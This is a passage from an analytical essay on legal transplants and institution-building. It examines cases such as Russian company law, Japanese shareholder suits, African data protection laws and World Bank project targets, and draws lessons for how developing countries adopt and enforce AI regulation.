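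The $3,785 figure is a rough estimate, and the paper's margin of error runs from about $2,000 to about $7,000. The calculation also assumes that careless copying caused the lower income, and that nothing else about nineteenth-century Colombia explains both the copying and the lower income.

The effect held when the team moved disputed countries such as Mexico, Spain and the United States between groups, and it grew to 87% of a standard deviation when they used a different set of ratings, for 1997 and 1998. These checks address doubts about how individual countries were classified, but not the broader problem that the scholars who decided which countries had borrowed carefully already knew which had prospered. The ratings are also opinions. In her review *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, the legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt calls the study the most effective critique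 of the legal-family theory, but she warns that such ratings come second-hand, typically from think tanks and interest groups.

OECD membership is a more serious problem, because it has a larger effect in the equation than the manner of borrowing, and the two largely overlap. Of the 21 origins and receptive transplants, 18 were members, against four of the 28 unreceptive ones. The attempt to separate the two effects therefore depends heavily on the seven countries that break this pattern. The team suggest that bad transplants kept countries out of the OECD, which would make membership partly a result of careful borrowing. They also argue that membership is not just a stand-in for wealth, because it had no effect of its own on income once they had allowed for legality, although it did have one in the 1997–98 data.

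Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan all count as unreceptive, yet all four were prosperous by the 1990s, so places can overcome a bad start. The evidence that adaptation helps is also thin, and adaptation is the one thing a government can choose. Of the eleven receptive transplants, five qualify only because their people already knew the law, and Italy and the Netherlands qualify on both familiarity and adaptation. Only Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan qualify through adaptation alone.

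### Why governments copy anyway

The legal historian Alan Watson thought that borrowing was the normal way for law to change. Roman law spread to societies that had little in common with Rome, often through lawyers who knew or cared little about how it had worked there. Lawyers like to cite a respected foreign source, he argued, and "borrowing is much easier than thinking". Pierre Legrand, at the other extreme, held that only a "meaningless form of words" crosses a border. Otto Kahn-Freund, whose position lay between theirs, compared some rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can fit to another car, and others to a kidney, which the new body may reject. He thought politics was becoming the main cause of rejection, especially where a rule affects organised interests.

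Watson and Berkowitz's team can both be right. Watson explains how rules get into the statute book, and the team's own count supports him, since 39 of its 49 countries were borrowers. The team's finding concerns what happens after adoption. Kahn-Freund's distinction is probably more useful for AI. A definition of an AI system or a method for testing one is closer to his carburettor, which transfers easily. A regulator's power to take a product off the market affects companies and ministries directly, and its success depends on whether local courts and politicians will support it.

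Some governments adopt foreign rules that seem to be against their interests. Morin and Gold (2014), in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, studied this puzzle using an index of intellectual property rules in 121 developing countries over more than 14 years. They describe five causes. Emulation, borrowing a solution to a problem of one's own, matters least when interests conflict. The other four usually work together:

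- **Coercion:** a powerful state threatens sanctions, which can start the process but works on only a few countries at a time and causes resentment.
- **Contracts:** a treaty offers something in return, such as access to the American market for countries that adopt American rules on investor protection.
- **Competition:** countries outside the treaty copy the rules so as not to lose trade or investment to those inside it.
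- **Socialisation:** officials, academics and campaigners come to believe that the foreign rule is right.

Coercion fades over time, and the other three mechanisms largely replace it. The conditions development banks attach to loans fall somewhere between coercion and contract. Morin and Gold count rules on the books, not enforcement, so their work explains why countries adopt a law but not whether anyone uses it. But the reason for adopting a law affects its use. A ministry that copies a law to secure a trade deal has met its goal once the law passes, and may have little interest in it afterwards.

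### Russia's company law and Japan's shareholder suits

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia quickly sold off its state enterprises and adopted a new company law. Berkowitz's team called the law the most sophisticated in the region, yet managers and controlling owners routinely violated the rights of other shareholders. Fox and Heller (2000, New York University Law Review) cite an OECD survey of Russia from the late 1990s that listed corporate governance among the barriers to restructuring and investment.

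Russia's drafters tried hard to avoid careless copying, although critics often cite the country as a case of it. Kraakman and Black (1996), in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law*, describe the model statute they helped write, which became the basis of the Russian law. They argued that Western statutes were unsuitable for a country with weak courts and companies controlled by a few owners. Their statute relied instead on clear rules and shareholder votes that outside investors could use to protect themselves with little help from judges.

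Four years later, in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, the same two authors and a Russian colleague explained what had gone wrong (Kraakman, Black and Tarassova 2000). They had hoped that private owners would revive the economy. In their view, the government had sold its largest enterprises cheaply to "crooks", who stripped the firms' assets and used the money to corrupt officials and block reforms that would have restrained the new owners. Woodruff (2003), in *Property Rights in Context*, compares Russia with Poland and puts more weight on incentives, arguing that breaking company law was far more profitable in Russia because of how the state had privatised its firms.

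In both explanations, the main problem lay outside the statute. Foreign experts had adapted it to weak courts, but the people with the most power over Russian companies gained more by breaking it than by using it. For a law on AI, the comparable question is what a company or ministry stands to gain or lose by ignoring it.

Japan imported the shareholder derivative suit in 1950, while American occupation authorities were directing company law reform. In such a suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. According to West's *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law* (2001), the new Japanese code used a 1933 Illinois statute as its model. Shareholders filed only about 20 derivative suits over the next forty years. Many observers put this down to a Japanese dislike of litigation.

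Fujita (2005), in *Transformation of the Management Liability Regime in Japan*, gives a more ordinary reason. Courts charged a filing fee in proportion to the damages claimed, so a shareholder had to pay a large sum to start a case whose winnings would go to the company. In 1993 parliament set a flat fee of ¥8,200. Pending suits rose from 86 at the end of 1993 to 220 at the end of 1999. Judges and legislators then changed the law in response, as Berkowitz's team would expect. Courts started ordering plaintiffs to post a bond when directors could show signs that the plaintiffs were acting in bad faith. Parliament rewrote the rules for excusing directors from liability in 2001 and 2005, and judges developed protections for honest business decisions.

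The fee may not be the whole explanation. Puchniak finds in *Japan's love for derivative actions* that neither shareholders nor their lawyers usually stand to gain much from suing. He attributes many cases to political activists, and others to *sokaiya*, professional extortionists who threaten companies. West (2001) reports in *Why Shareholders Sue* that most plaintiffs lose and few settle, though he thinks lawyers' incentives explain most suits. Studies of share prices have not established whether the change improved Japanese companies. People use the imported law and judges develop it, but whether it does much good is still open.

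Japan was one of the study's receptive countries, with a long record of careful borrowing, yet its derivative suit rule went almost unused for 43 years. Other Japanese reforms have also been slow. *Long Legal Transplants* (McGinty 2022) describes changes to the rules on directors' pay that have taken twenty years. An evaluator who visited Japan in 1985 would probably have called the derivative suit a failure and blamed the culture. It is worth checking what a new law costs an ordinary person to use before drawing that conclusion.

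### Data protection laws in Africa

The closest precedent for AI rules is data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over information about them and requires organisations to have a legal reason for using it. Many African governments have used the GDPR as a model. They had a commercial reason to do so, because the EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate.

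Data protection laws have spread quickly across Africa. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma, 2025) counted 36 of the African Union's 55 member states with comprehensive laws in January 2024. By April 2026, 44 had such laws and 37 had working authorities, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). The payments company Yellow Card gives slightly higher totals. Its 2025 report counted 39 countries with laws and 34 with authorities, according to TechTrends' *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators*. A year later, the company counted 45 and 39. TechEconomy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws* (2026) names Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi as the latest to legislate.

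These counts cover laws on paper, but there is also some evidence that the laws are used. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports Uganda's first criminal conviction, in July 2025, which sent a director of a digital lender to prison for using personal data without consent. Nigeria's commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice $500,000. *SA’s data legislation advancing but gaps remain* (Tredger, 2026) reports that South Africa's Information Regulator fined First National Bank R1 million after a breach of customers' data. The fine was a tenth of the legal maximum and probably does little to deter one of the country's largest banks.

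The South African regulator's caseload may be a better sign than its fines of whether the law works. By August 2026 it had received more than 8,000 reports of data breaches, 1,220 of them since April (about eight a day), according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *InfoReg concerned by 'alarming' rate of data breaches*. Many organisations evidently take the duty to report seriously, but the figure does not show how many fail to report or what the regulator does with each report. Authorities elsewhere lack resources. In September the chair of the Senegalese parliament's law committee called for stronger powers and resources for data authorities across Africa, according to allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026).

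Perhaps the strongest evidence that copied laws can work comes from Kenya, where the government introduced a biometric identity system, Huduma Namba, before it had a proper data protection law. Campaigners went to court, and in October 2021 the High Court ruled that the roll-out of the identity cards was unlawful because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as the Data Protection Act of 2019 requires. Kenya had taken that requirement from the GDPR, and within two years of the Act's passage local lawyers had used it successfully against their own government.

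Some governments have also adapted the European model. Ambrock, in *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle*, praises Tanzania for phasing in the duties, whereas many Balkan states adopted all the European duties at once. Tanzania's High Court regularly consults EU judgments when it interprets the national law, so its judges use some European case law as well as the adapted text. Regulators are also writing their own detailed rules. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) lists nine draft documents from Uganda's authority, including proposed exemptions from registration. It also lists Algerian rules that require employers to get permission before installing cameras at work.

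On this record, data protection laws have done better than most of the commercial codes of the 1990s, perhaps partly because ordinary people could see what they were for. People whose phone contacts have received threatening messages from a lending app understand why a lender should need consent to use personal data.

### What other countries take from the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, and sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must check these systems against the rules before selling them and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

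Brazil has borrowed much of this structure. Bill 2338 of 2023, which its Senate passed in December 2024, would ban systems of "excessive risk" and put extra duties on high-risk ones. It departs from the EU Act by giving people broader rights to an explanation, to challenge a decision and to ask for human review, by making AI companies pay for the copyrighted works they use in training, and by having the existing data protection authority coordinate oversight. Before the Senate debated the bill, a commission of jurists spent most of 2022 holding hearings and comparing foreign rules. Berkowitz's team classed Brazil's nineteenth-century codes as an unreceptive transplant, but they treated this kind of research as a sign of an informed choice.

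South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, keeps the European idea of graded duties but is lighter than the EU Act. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires labels on AI-generated content, but it bans nothing outright. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a minor expense for a large foreign company. The EU Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

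Kenya has no AI law, but its Data Protection Act already gives people a right, modelled on the GDPR, not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone. Elsewhere in Africa, TechTrends' *45 African Countries Have Enacted Data Protection Legislation, Yellow Card Report* (2026) counts sixteen national AI strategies and names Nigeria, Angola, Morocco and Namibia as the countries closest to binding rules. Their drafters have more than one foreign model to choose from. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni's *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* examines American, Chinese and EU influence on the continent's rules.

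Lawyers in these countries will have to make any borrowed rules work. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, put written questions to 27 Nigerian lawyers and held a discussion with seven more. The participants wanted rules adapted to Nigeria instead of a foreign framework, and had little confidence in the institutions that would enforce either. The 27 were volunteers from a group of about 400, so their answers are weak evidence about the profession. But on the Berkowitz account, such doubts among the people who would bring the cases are a warning sign.

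### Whether companies will apply EU rules everywhere

If AI companies followed EU rules in every country, a government outside the EU might need less law of its own. Columbia law professor Anu Bradford called this practice the Brussels effect in her 2020 book of that name. The EU market is too large for most companies to give up, so they must meet its rules there. If making a separate version for other countries costs more than it saves, they apply the EU standard everywhere.

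Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that companies were likely to follow parts of the EU's AI Act outside the EU, particularly large American companies with high-risk systems. When a developer documents its training data or tests a model for dangerous abilities, that work covers the model's users in every country. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution (2022) expected a more limited effect. He thought it would be strong for AI inside products that already trade under international standards, such as medical devices, and weaker for software that a company can adjust by country. For example, a recruitment firm can add human review to its service in Spain and leave it out in Peru.

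Companies can also withhold a product from a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer EU users a forthcoming model that could handle both images and text, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment there. EU rules had not shaped the model that users elsewhere received.

Companies have differed on whether to extend GDPR rights to users outside the EU. In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would give the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. About 1.5 billion Facebook users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the GDPR. That spring, before the regulation took effect, Facebook moved them to contracts with its American parent company. It said that it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but a user in Lagos or Nairobi could no longer complain to the Irish regulator if it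 did not.

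## Institutions that look right but do not work

Governments copy the agencies that apply laws much as they copy the laws themselves. A new agency can have a director, a budget and a legal mandate without changing how officials and companies behave. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) calls this isomorphic mimicry, a term taken from sociologists who study why organisations come to resemble one another. According to the paper, the resemblance also hides the agency's inability to do its job.

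Mozambique is a mild example. After its civil war, the government rewrote its budget laws and brought in a modern payments system. By the donors' own criteria, its financial management was better than that of any other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But its scores averaged a B for what the laws and procedures required and a C for what officials did in practice. Budget documents were excellent, but information on how ministries spent the money was poor. Officials told researchers that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they did not have. The reforms did help money move through the government faster.

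### Who gains from an agency that does little

An organisation can justify its existence by its results or by its resemblance to a respected model. Results take years and may never come, but a new agency can resemble the model from the day it opens.

The government gains because it can show donors and critics that it has acted, without threatening any powerful people who profit from weak enforcement. The donor gains because it can report a finished reform before the project closes, and its staff gain too. Pritchett and colleagues describe aid organisations that reward employees for managing large portfolios with little fuss and resist rigorous evaluation because it might document a failure nobody could ignore. Buch, Buntaine and Parks (2015), in *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, cite research finding that World Bank staff's pay and promotion depend mainly on getting loans approved and paid out.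 In a difficult country, an employee who recommends international "best practice" is also safer than one who tries something new and fails.

If an agency's standing depends on looking like a foreign model, its staff soon learn that a manager who departs from the model to solve a local problem takes a risk for no reward. This harms the people the agency should protect, who may not know it exists.

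The arrangement survives failure because the usual remedies do not change these incentives. A donor can propose a better policy, train the staff, run the next project through a separate unit, or spend more. These remedies are reasonable, but each takes several years to fail. Some make matters worse by giving a weak agency more work than it can handle, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing.

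India tried several of these remedies in its schools. In 1996 researchers visited rural schools in selected states and found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose, and many people regarded the programme as a success. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48%.

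Copying sometimes works. Hand washing prevents infection even when people do not know why, and a vaccine does not have to be reinvented for each country. Pritchett and colleagues worry about copying in work that depends on many separate judgements by officials who deal directly with the public, such as policing, teaching and court reform. Deciding which AI systems to withdraw also depends on judgement, so arrangements for it are riskier to copy than test methods.

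### How World Bank projects chose their targets

Buch and colleagues tested part of this account on 250 World Bank environmental projects that ended between 2003 and 2009 and had spent more than a tenth of their money on strengthening environmental institutions. They extracted 826 targets for institutional development from the evaluations written after each project. Three research assistants independently sorted each target into one of three categories.

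| Category | What the target records | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A body, law or policy exists or has a certain structure | Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency has offices in all ten regions | 285 |
| Action | An agency did something, with no measure of the result | Argentina regularly updates its forest inventory | 161 |
| Function | A change in the environment or in a policy outcome | The share of its water that Senegal's water company cannot account for | 380 |

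All three assistants agreed on 72% of the targets, and one author settled the rest. For the main analysis, the team grouped action targets with form targets because training 200 people, like passing a law, may not improve results.

World Bank staff and officials of the borrowing country negotiate each project's targets, and the Bank's rules leave them wide discretion. The researchers explain the negotiators' choices with two imaginary countries. Country A depends on aid and borrows from the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that lends cheaply to poor countries. IDA allocates money by a formula that includes how well earlier projects met their targets, so Country A is rewarded for meeting a target of either kind. Country B is richer and borrows on terms closer to the market, where such formulas usually do not apply. Its voters and investors care about clean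 water and reliable services, and hardly at all about a new ministry, so Country B gains almost nothing from a form target.

Form targets are also easier to meet and sustain. Comparing targets within the same projects, the team estimated that an average municipal project had a 79% chance of meeting a form target and a 73% chance of meeting a function target. The gap widened after the project closed, when the chance of sustaining the achievement was 96% for form and 59% for function. If a country collects its reward only when it both meets a target and sustains it, its chances are about 76% for form (0.79 × 0.96) and 43% for function (0.73 × 0.59). A function target then has the higher expected reward only if its reward is nearly 1.8 times as large, before counting the extra effort. Country A chooses form because its two rewards are about equal, while Country B chooses function because its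 reward for function is much larger.

The data fit this model. The team measured dependence by IDA's share of the project's funding, its share of all the Bank's lending to the country, income per head, and the Bank's income category. On each measure, more dependent countries were about 20 percentage points less likely to choose function targets. In the first version of the analysis, for example, moving from no IDA money to all IDA money lowers the log-odds of a function target by 0.78, which would reduce an even chance to 31%.

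The effect of dependence did not change when the team accounted for whether a country had an environment ministry and how old it was, or, in other versions of the analysis, did the same for a national environmental law. They ran these checks because poor countries might simply have been at an earlier stage, and a country without an environment ministry might sensibly make creating one its first target. When the team used their original equations to predict the targets of 79 newer projects, approved between 2009 and 2011, dependence still helped to predict the choice. Their earlier finding that countries with more income from natural resources chose more function targets did not hold up in the new data.

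Even after these checks, some of the 20 points may reflect what governments could measure rather than what donors rewarded. A ministry can be ten years old and still own no air-quality monitors, so it cannot promise fewer days of bad air. All four measures of dependence also correlate with poverty, and poor countries tend to have weaker statistics and fewer trained staff.

Projects reviewed by the Bank's environment managers were much less likely to have function targets, an effect about twice as large as that of dependence. Buch and colleagues think borrowers care less about purely environmental projects and so choose easy targets for them. Another possible explanation is that a water company's losses are easier to measure than the health of a forest.

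The team studied how people chose targets, so they have no direct evidence that form targets make institutions worse. The 96% survival rate means only that most of the agencies still existed, not that they worked. The researchers could find later data for just 42% of the targets, and the sample covers one bank and one sector. Their explanation also does not cover governments that measure form without a donor to impress. India pays for its AI programme itself, yet it reported progress to parliament in centres, laboratories and fellowships, so ministers evidently favour visible outputs even without donors.

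### AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

The distinction between form and function also applies to counts of AI laws and institutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and territories and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer. The sample includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and most of the jurisdictions in it do not depend on aid.

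The researchers looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models and checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, or fifteen if state and emirate rules are excluded. The table shows counts like this one alongside figures for legal force.

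| What exists | What has force |
|---|---|
| 382 provisions across the four areas | 85 (22%) are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have none |
| 136 provisions on testing and checking, in sixteen jurisdictions | Six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model |
| 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents | Three set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report |
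| Eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI | One of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, can act on what it finds |
| 31 public bodies created specifically for AI | Four have enforcement powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill |

A donor that used the left-hand column as its target would conclude that most of the work was done. The EU and Brazil together account for more than half of the binding provisions. Kenya has rules or plans in all four areas, but none are binding. Its AI bill would create a commissioner with enforcement powers, but the bill was still in committee at the researchers' data cutoff of 30 July 2026. The researchers counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so they left out the Data Protection Act, which Kenyan campaigners used against their government's identity cards.

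Most provisions that call for a test name a method, such as safety testing, but set no threshold or condition for failure. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 allow the organisation responsible for a model or system to assess itself.

These figures do not prove mimicry. Schwab and colleagues coded what legal texts require and what powers they grant, but did not study whether agencies have the staff or skill to use those powers. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers and tests the models that companies choose to submit, but it is able to do the testing. An institute that announced tests it could not run would be engaged in mimicry, yet the two could look the same in a table of legal powers. Rich countries also built evaluation bodies without enforcement powers, so donor pressure cannot be the general explanation.

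Only nine of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified are dedicated AI regulators, and close to four in five existed before they took on AI. The researchers also warn against reading this as a failed attempt to govern AI models. Many governments may have chosen to regulate the banks, ministries and online platforms that use AI because they mostly cannot regulate foreign developers.

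Isomorphic mimicry would produce nearly the opposite pattern, with many new agencies that look modern but lack power. Nearly three in five of the older bodies have enforcement powers, compared with four of the 31 created for AI and about 48% of all 144. A government that makes its bank supervisor responsible for AI will score low on a count of new institutions but may still have better oversight.

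Non-binding rules can also gain force later. Voluntary commitments may become shared tests and then conditions buyers insist on. Schwab and colleagues found some signs that guidance can already have such force. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer protection agency recommended that businesses disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to another expert, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

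The evidence for each of these cases comes mostly from one or two experts. In the first two, the body that issued the guidance already controlled something the company needed, such as a licence or government contracts. Canada's voluntary code for AI developers has no such backing, and an expert there said it carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it. A new institute that hopes its advice will become rules should probably first ask who could refuse a licence or a purchase based on that advice.

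### Readiness scores

Donors and governments often use an index to decide what a country lacks. An AI readiness index gives each country a score for its laws, strategies, skills and infrastructure. Cybersecurity has had similar instruments for longer. The most widely used is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which its developers and partners, including the World Bank, have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries.

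*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes how assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups. They then place the country at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic", on each of many aspects of policy, public awareness, education, law and technical standards. Donors increasingly use the results to decide where to send money and advisers.

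The method records what people who work in or near national institutions know about them. A country can move up a stage by passing a data protection law, or by running a publicity campaign on online safety, even if the campaign reached few people in a language they understand. Albayaydh and Flechais, drawing on their experience of these assessments and on fieldwork in Jordanian homes, describe a household in Amman where a domestic worker may not know that a camera in the living room sends pictures to someone's phone. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but she could not name any authority to complain to. They also cite studies of Uganda that found national scores improving faster than actual practice.

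The researchers accept that the model assesses national institutions, as its designers intended. But when a funder treats the readiness score as a measure of how well people are protected, the score becomes a form target for a whole country. If money depends on the score, a government has the same reason as Country A to raise it as cheaply as possible, and a new strategy costs less than a working complaints office.

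AI readiness indices may be less reliable still. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven of them that found an average correlation of only 33–47%. Squaring those figures suggests that one index accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in another. A country could therefore rise in one ranking and fall in another without any change in how it governs AI. An index can still serve as a checklist of missing laws and skills, but a change in a country's score is weak evidence that a programme worked.

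### Three targets rewritten

Programmes to build AI oversight commonly promise a strategy, some trained officials and an institute. The targets below show the function each might serve. The numbers are illustrative, and a real programme would first have to measure its starting point.

| Usual target | How to meet it without any oversight | Function target | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government adopts a national AI strategy | Publish a document | Wrong decisions among benefit refusals made with AI fall from 20% to 10% in three years | Independent caseworkers decide a random sample of refusals again |
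| 500 officials complete a course on AI | Enrol people who never handle AI | The share of newly bought government AI systems with a serious fault falls by half | An outside laboratory tests a random sample each year |
| An AI safety institute opens | Rent an office and issue reports | Companies or public buyers fix, restrict or drop 70% of the systems in which the institute finds a serious fault, within six months | A second laboratory confirms the fault and retests the system |

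The first target is a reduction in one harm that a strategy might name. Checking for it need not be expensive, since about 200 refusals from before the change and 200 from after would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level.

The third target would expose the gap between testing a model and acting on the result, which Schwab and colleagues found in ten of their eleven jurisdictions. Funders would have to close that gap early, perhaps by writing the institute's tests into government purchasing rules, instead of discovering it after the money had run out.

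Function targets can also be gamed. An institute could report only faults that are easy to fix, so a second laboratory should judge whether the faults were serious. A target for fewer reported incidents would be worse, because an agency could meet it by discouraging reports. India's AI guidelines instead propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty.

An agency also has less control over its results than over its opening date, and an honest institute may miss its target because a foreign developer ignores it. Pritchett and colleagues favour experiments with the Cash on Delivery proposal, under which a donor and a government agree on a result, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays once it does. Buch and colleagues caution that such schemes depend on good measures. The schemes also leave a poor government to fund the first years'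 salaries itself. A workable compromise might be to pay for the office and staff in advance, record them as costs rather than achievements, and count as success only what the independent checks find, including one made two years after the funding ends.

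## Ownership: who asks for a reform, who decides and who pays

A function target helps little unless someone in the country wants the function. Aid agencies call this ownership, meaning the degree to which people in the receiving country choose, lead and would pay for a reform themselves. Ownership is easier to claim than to observe, but four narrower questions usually have factual answers: who proposed the reform, who drafted it, whose budget pays for it, and who would defend it if the donor left.

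Different groups can control different parts of the same project. At CEPED in Brazil, local professors designed the course but depended on American funders to pay for it.

### Loans in exchange for reform

The World Bank relied heavily on conditionality in the 1980s. It began making adjustment loans, which governments received in return for changes such as freer trade or the sale of state companies. Edwards (2007), in *Legal Transplants and Economics*, argues that these loans made Jamaica, Kenya and the Philippines change their laws without real consultation. She blames the loans for the countries' worsening economies, which improved somewhat after the Bank began considering local politics in the late 1980s. But all three countries borrowed because they were already in trouble, so their economies might have worsened anyway.

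*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) used many more cases. It started with 272 adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, with political data for 220 of them and nearly complete data for 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board and not to the Bank's managers, had judged whether each reform took place. It rated 65 of the 182 (36%) as failures.

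| Average for each group | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Government had won power in an election | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Conditions in the loan | 45 | 44 |
| Size of the loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

The two groups differ in their politics but hardly at all in the number of conditions or the amount of money. Loans that get more supervision tend to do worse, probably because the Bank sends more staff when a loan is going badly. To correct for this, Dollar and Svensson predicted each loan's staff time from facts such as the country's region and population, which affect staffing but, they argue, not success. They then found no relationship between staff time and success. They concluded that the role of donors is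 "to identify reformers not to create them".

This correction roughly tripled the margins of error, so the method could have missed a moderate effect. The political model classified only 75% of the loans correctly, and guessing that every loan would succeed would have been right about 64% of the time. None of its variables measures whether a government wanted the reform, though such a wish may be more common where there are elections and stability. Because every country in the sample had a loan, the study cannot show whether lending itself makes reform more likely. Dollar and Svensson think that a loan may still help a sincere reformer by making it harder for a later government to reverse the reform.

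Repeating the loans did not help much either. *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly, 2005) examined the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans between 1980 and 1999. None of them both achieved reasonable growth and avoided all serious policy distortions.

Governments had little to lose by ignoring the loan conditions, which limits what these studies can show about outside pressure. Almost all the loans were paid out in full even when the government had not met the conditions. In the 1980s the Bank lent Zambia $212 million in four adjustment loans and cancelled less than 2% of it, although evaluators rated three of the four as failures.

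### Ministries that wanted the change

The World Bank's *Public Sector Reform* (2008) is a later evaluation of the Bank's work to improve central governments between 1999 and 2006. The Bank's independent evaluators drew on more than 460 projects since 1990 and studied 19 countries in depth. They left out courts and legal reform, so their findings apply more directly to AI regulators than to judges.

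Results varied by type of reform. Tax administration improved in more than three-quarters of the countries that had investment projects for it, and public financial management improved in about two-thirds of those that borrowed for it. Civil service management improved in fewer than half. Anti-corruption laws and commissions rarely succeeded, usually because political leaders and the courts did not support them.

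These differences largely follow the interests of the people in charge. A finance minister gains from a tax office that collects more money, and the evaluators credit finance ministries' strong ownership for much of the success in tax. Hiring on merit, by contrast, takes away jobs that politicians could have given to supporters. But the Bank had studied civil services less than a quarter as often as public finances, so weak preparation may explain some of the gap. Improvement was measured mostly by the Bank's own scores for its borrowers, which is another reason for caution.

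The evaluators concluded that success or failure depends mainly on what the government does, though the Bank's help also contributes. In Bangladesh, Bank staff prepared plans on the civil service and corruption when the government had no interest in them, and a later government that wanted reform used them. Donors can therefore do useful work before anyone in power wants a reform, provided they do not push for a law or a commission straight away. For AI, donors might pay for a study of how banks and ministries already use it and keep the results ready for a minister who asks.

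### When ownership became official policy

In 2005, donors and recipient governments made ownership one of the five principles of the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness. The others were alignment with the recipient's priorities, coordination among donors, a focus on results, and mutual accountability. More than 170 authorities endorsed the declaration and its 56 commitments.

*The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration* (2011), by an independent team led by Bernard Wood, drew on studies of 22 recipient countries and 18 donor agencies. It found that ownership had advanced furthest of the declaration's five principles and that aid was much less donor-driven than 20 to 25 years earlier. But with some striking exceptions, donors had changed less than recipients, although the declaration asked less of them. Most donors wanted recipients to meet high standards before the donors changed their own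 systems. Governments had also hoped to spend less time managing aid, but on the whole they did not.

The evidence has some gaps because countries and agencies volunteered for the evaluation, and the World Bank and the European Commission did not take part directly. In *Paris Declaration country evaluations*, Songco, Holvoet and Inberg (2012) reviewed the country reports and questioned the quality of the evidence in several of them.

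A harder problem is how the evaluators recognised ownership. They looked first for stronger national strategies and operational frameworks. A strategy is a document, so it can easily become a form target. In 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund began asking poor countries to write their own poverty reduction strategies before they could receive debt relief, and staff from both institutions assessed each strategy. A government that needed the relief had good reason to write what the staff would approve.

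The same can happen with an AI strategy. A donor asks for a national plan, and a ministry with few specialists accepts a donor-paid consultant, who reuses goals that donors have funded elsewhere. The cabinet adopts the plan, and the donor cites the adoption as proof that the government owns it. Everyone involved may act in good faith, and the ministry may even like the result. A reviewer could check which items the government had budgeted for before the donor arrived, and whether it has ever rejected a donor suggestion. If the plan changed nothing in the budget and the government accepted every suggestion, the plan probably belongs to the donor.

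### Joining the European Union

The main counterexample is the European Union's eastward enlargement. In 2004 and 2007 the EU admitted ten formerly communist countries, which first had to adopt its body of law. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, report that these countries adopted EU rules only selectively until the EU offered them membership, after which the conditions for joining became the main driver of change.

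They explain this with a bargaining model in which a government weighs the reward against the domestic cost of the reform. In a simplified form, it complies if

(*p* − *q*) × *R* > *C*

where *R* is the value of the reward, *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance of getting the reward if the government complies, and *q* is the chance of getting it anyway. EU membership was worth a great deal, and the EU could credibly refuse it, so *q* was close to zero. For Zambia's adjustment loans *q* was close to one. With an average loan of $53 million, of which the Bank cancelled less than 2%, meeting the conditions protected only about $1 million. That leaves out any effect on later loans, but the Bank went on lending.

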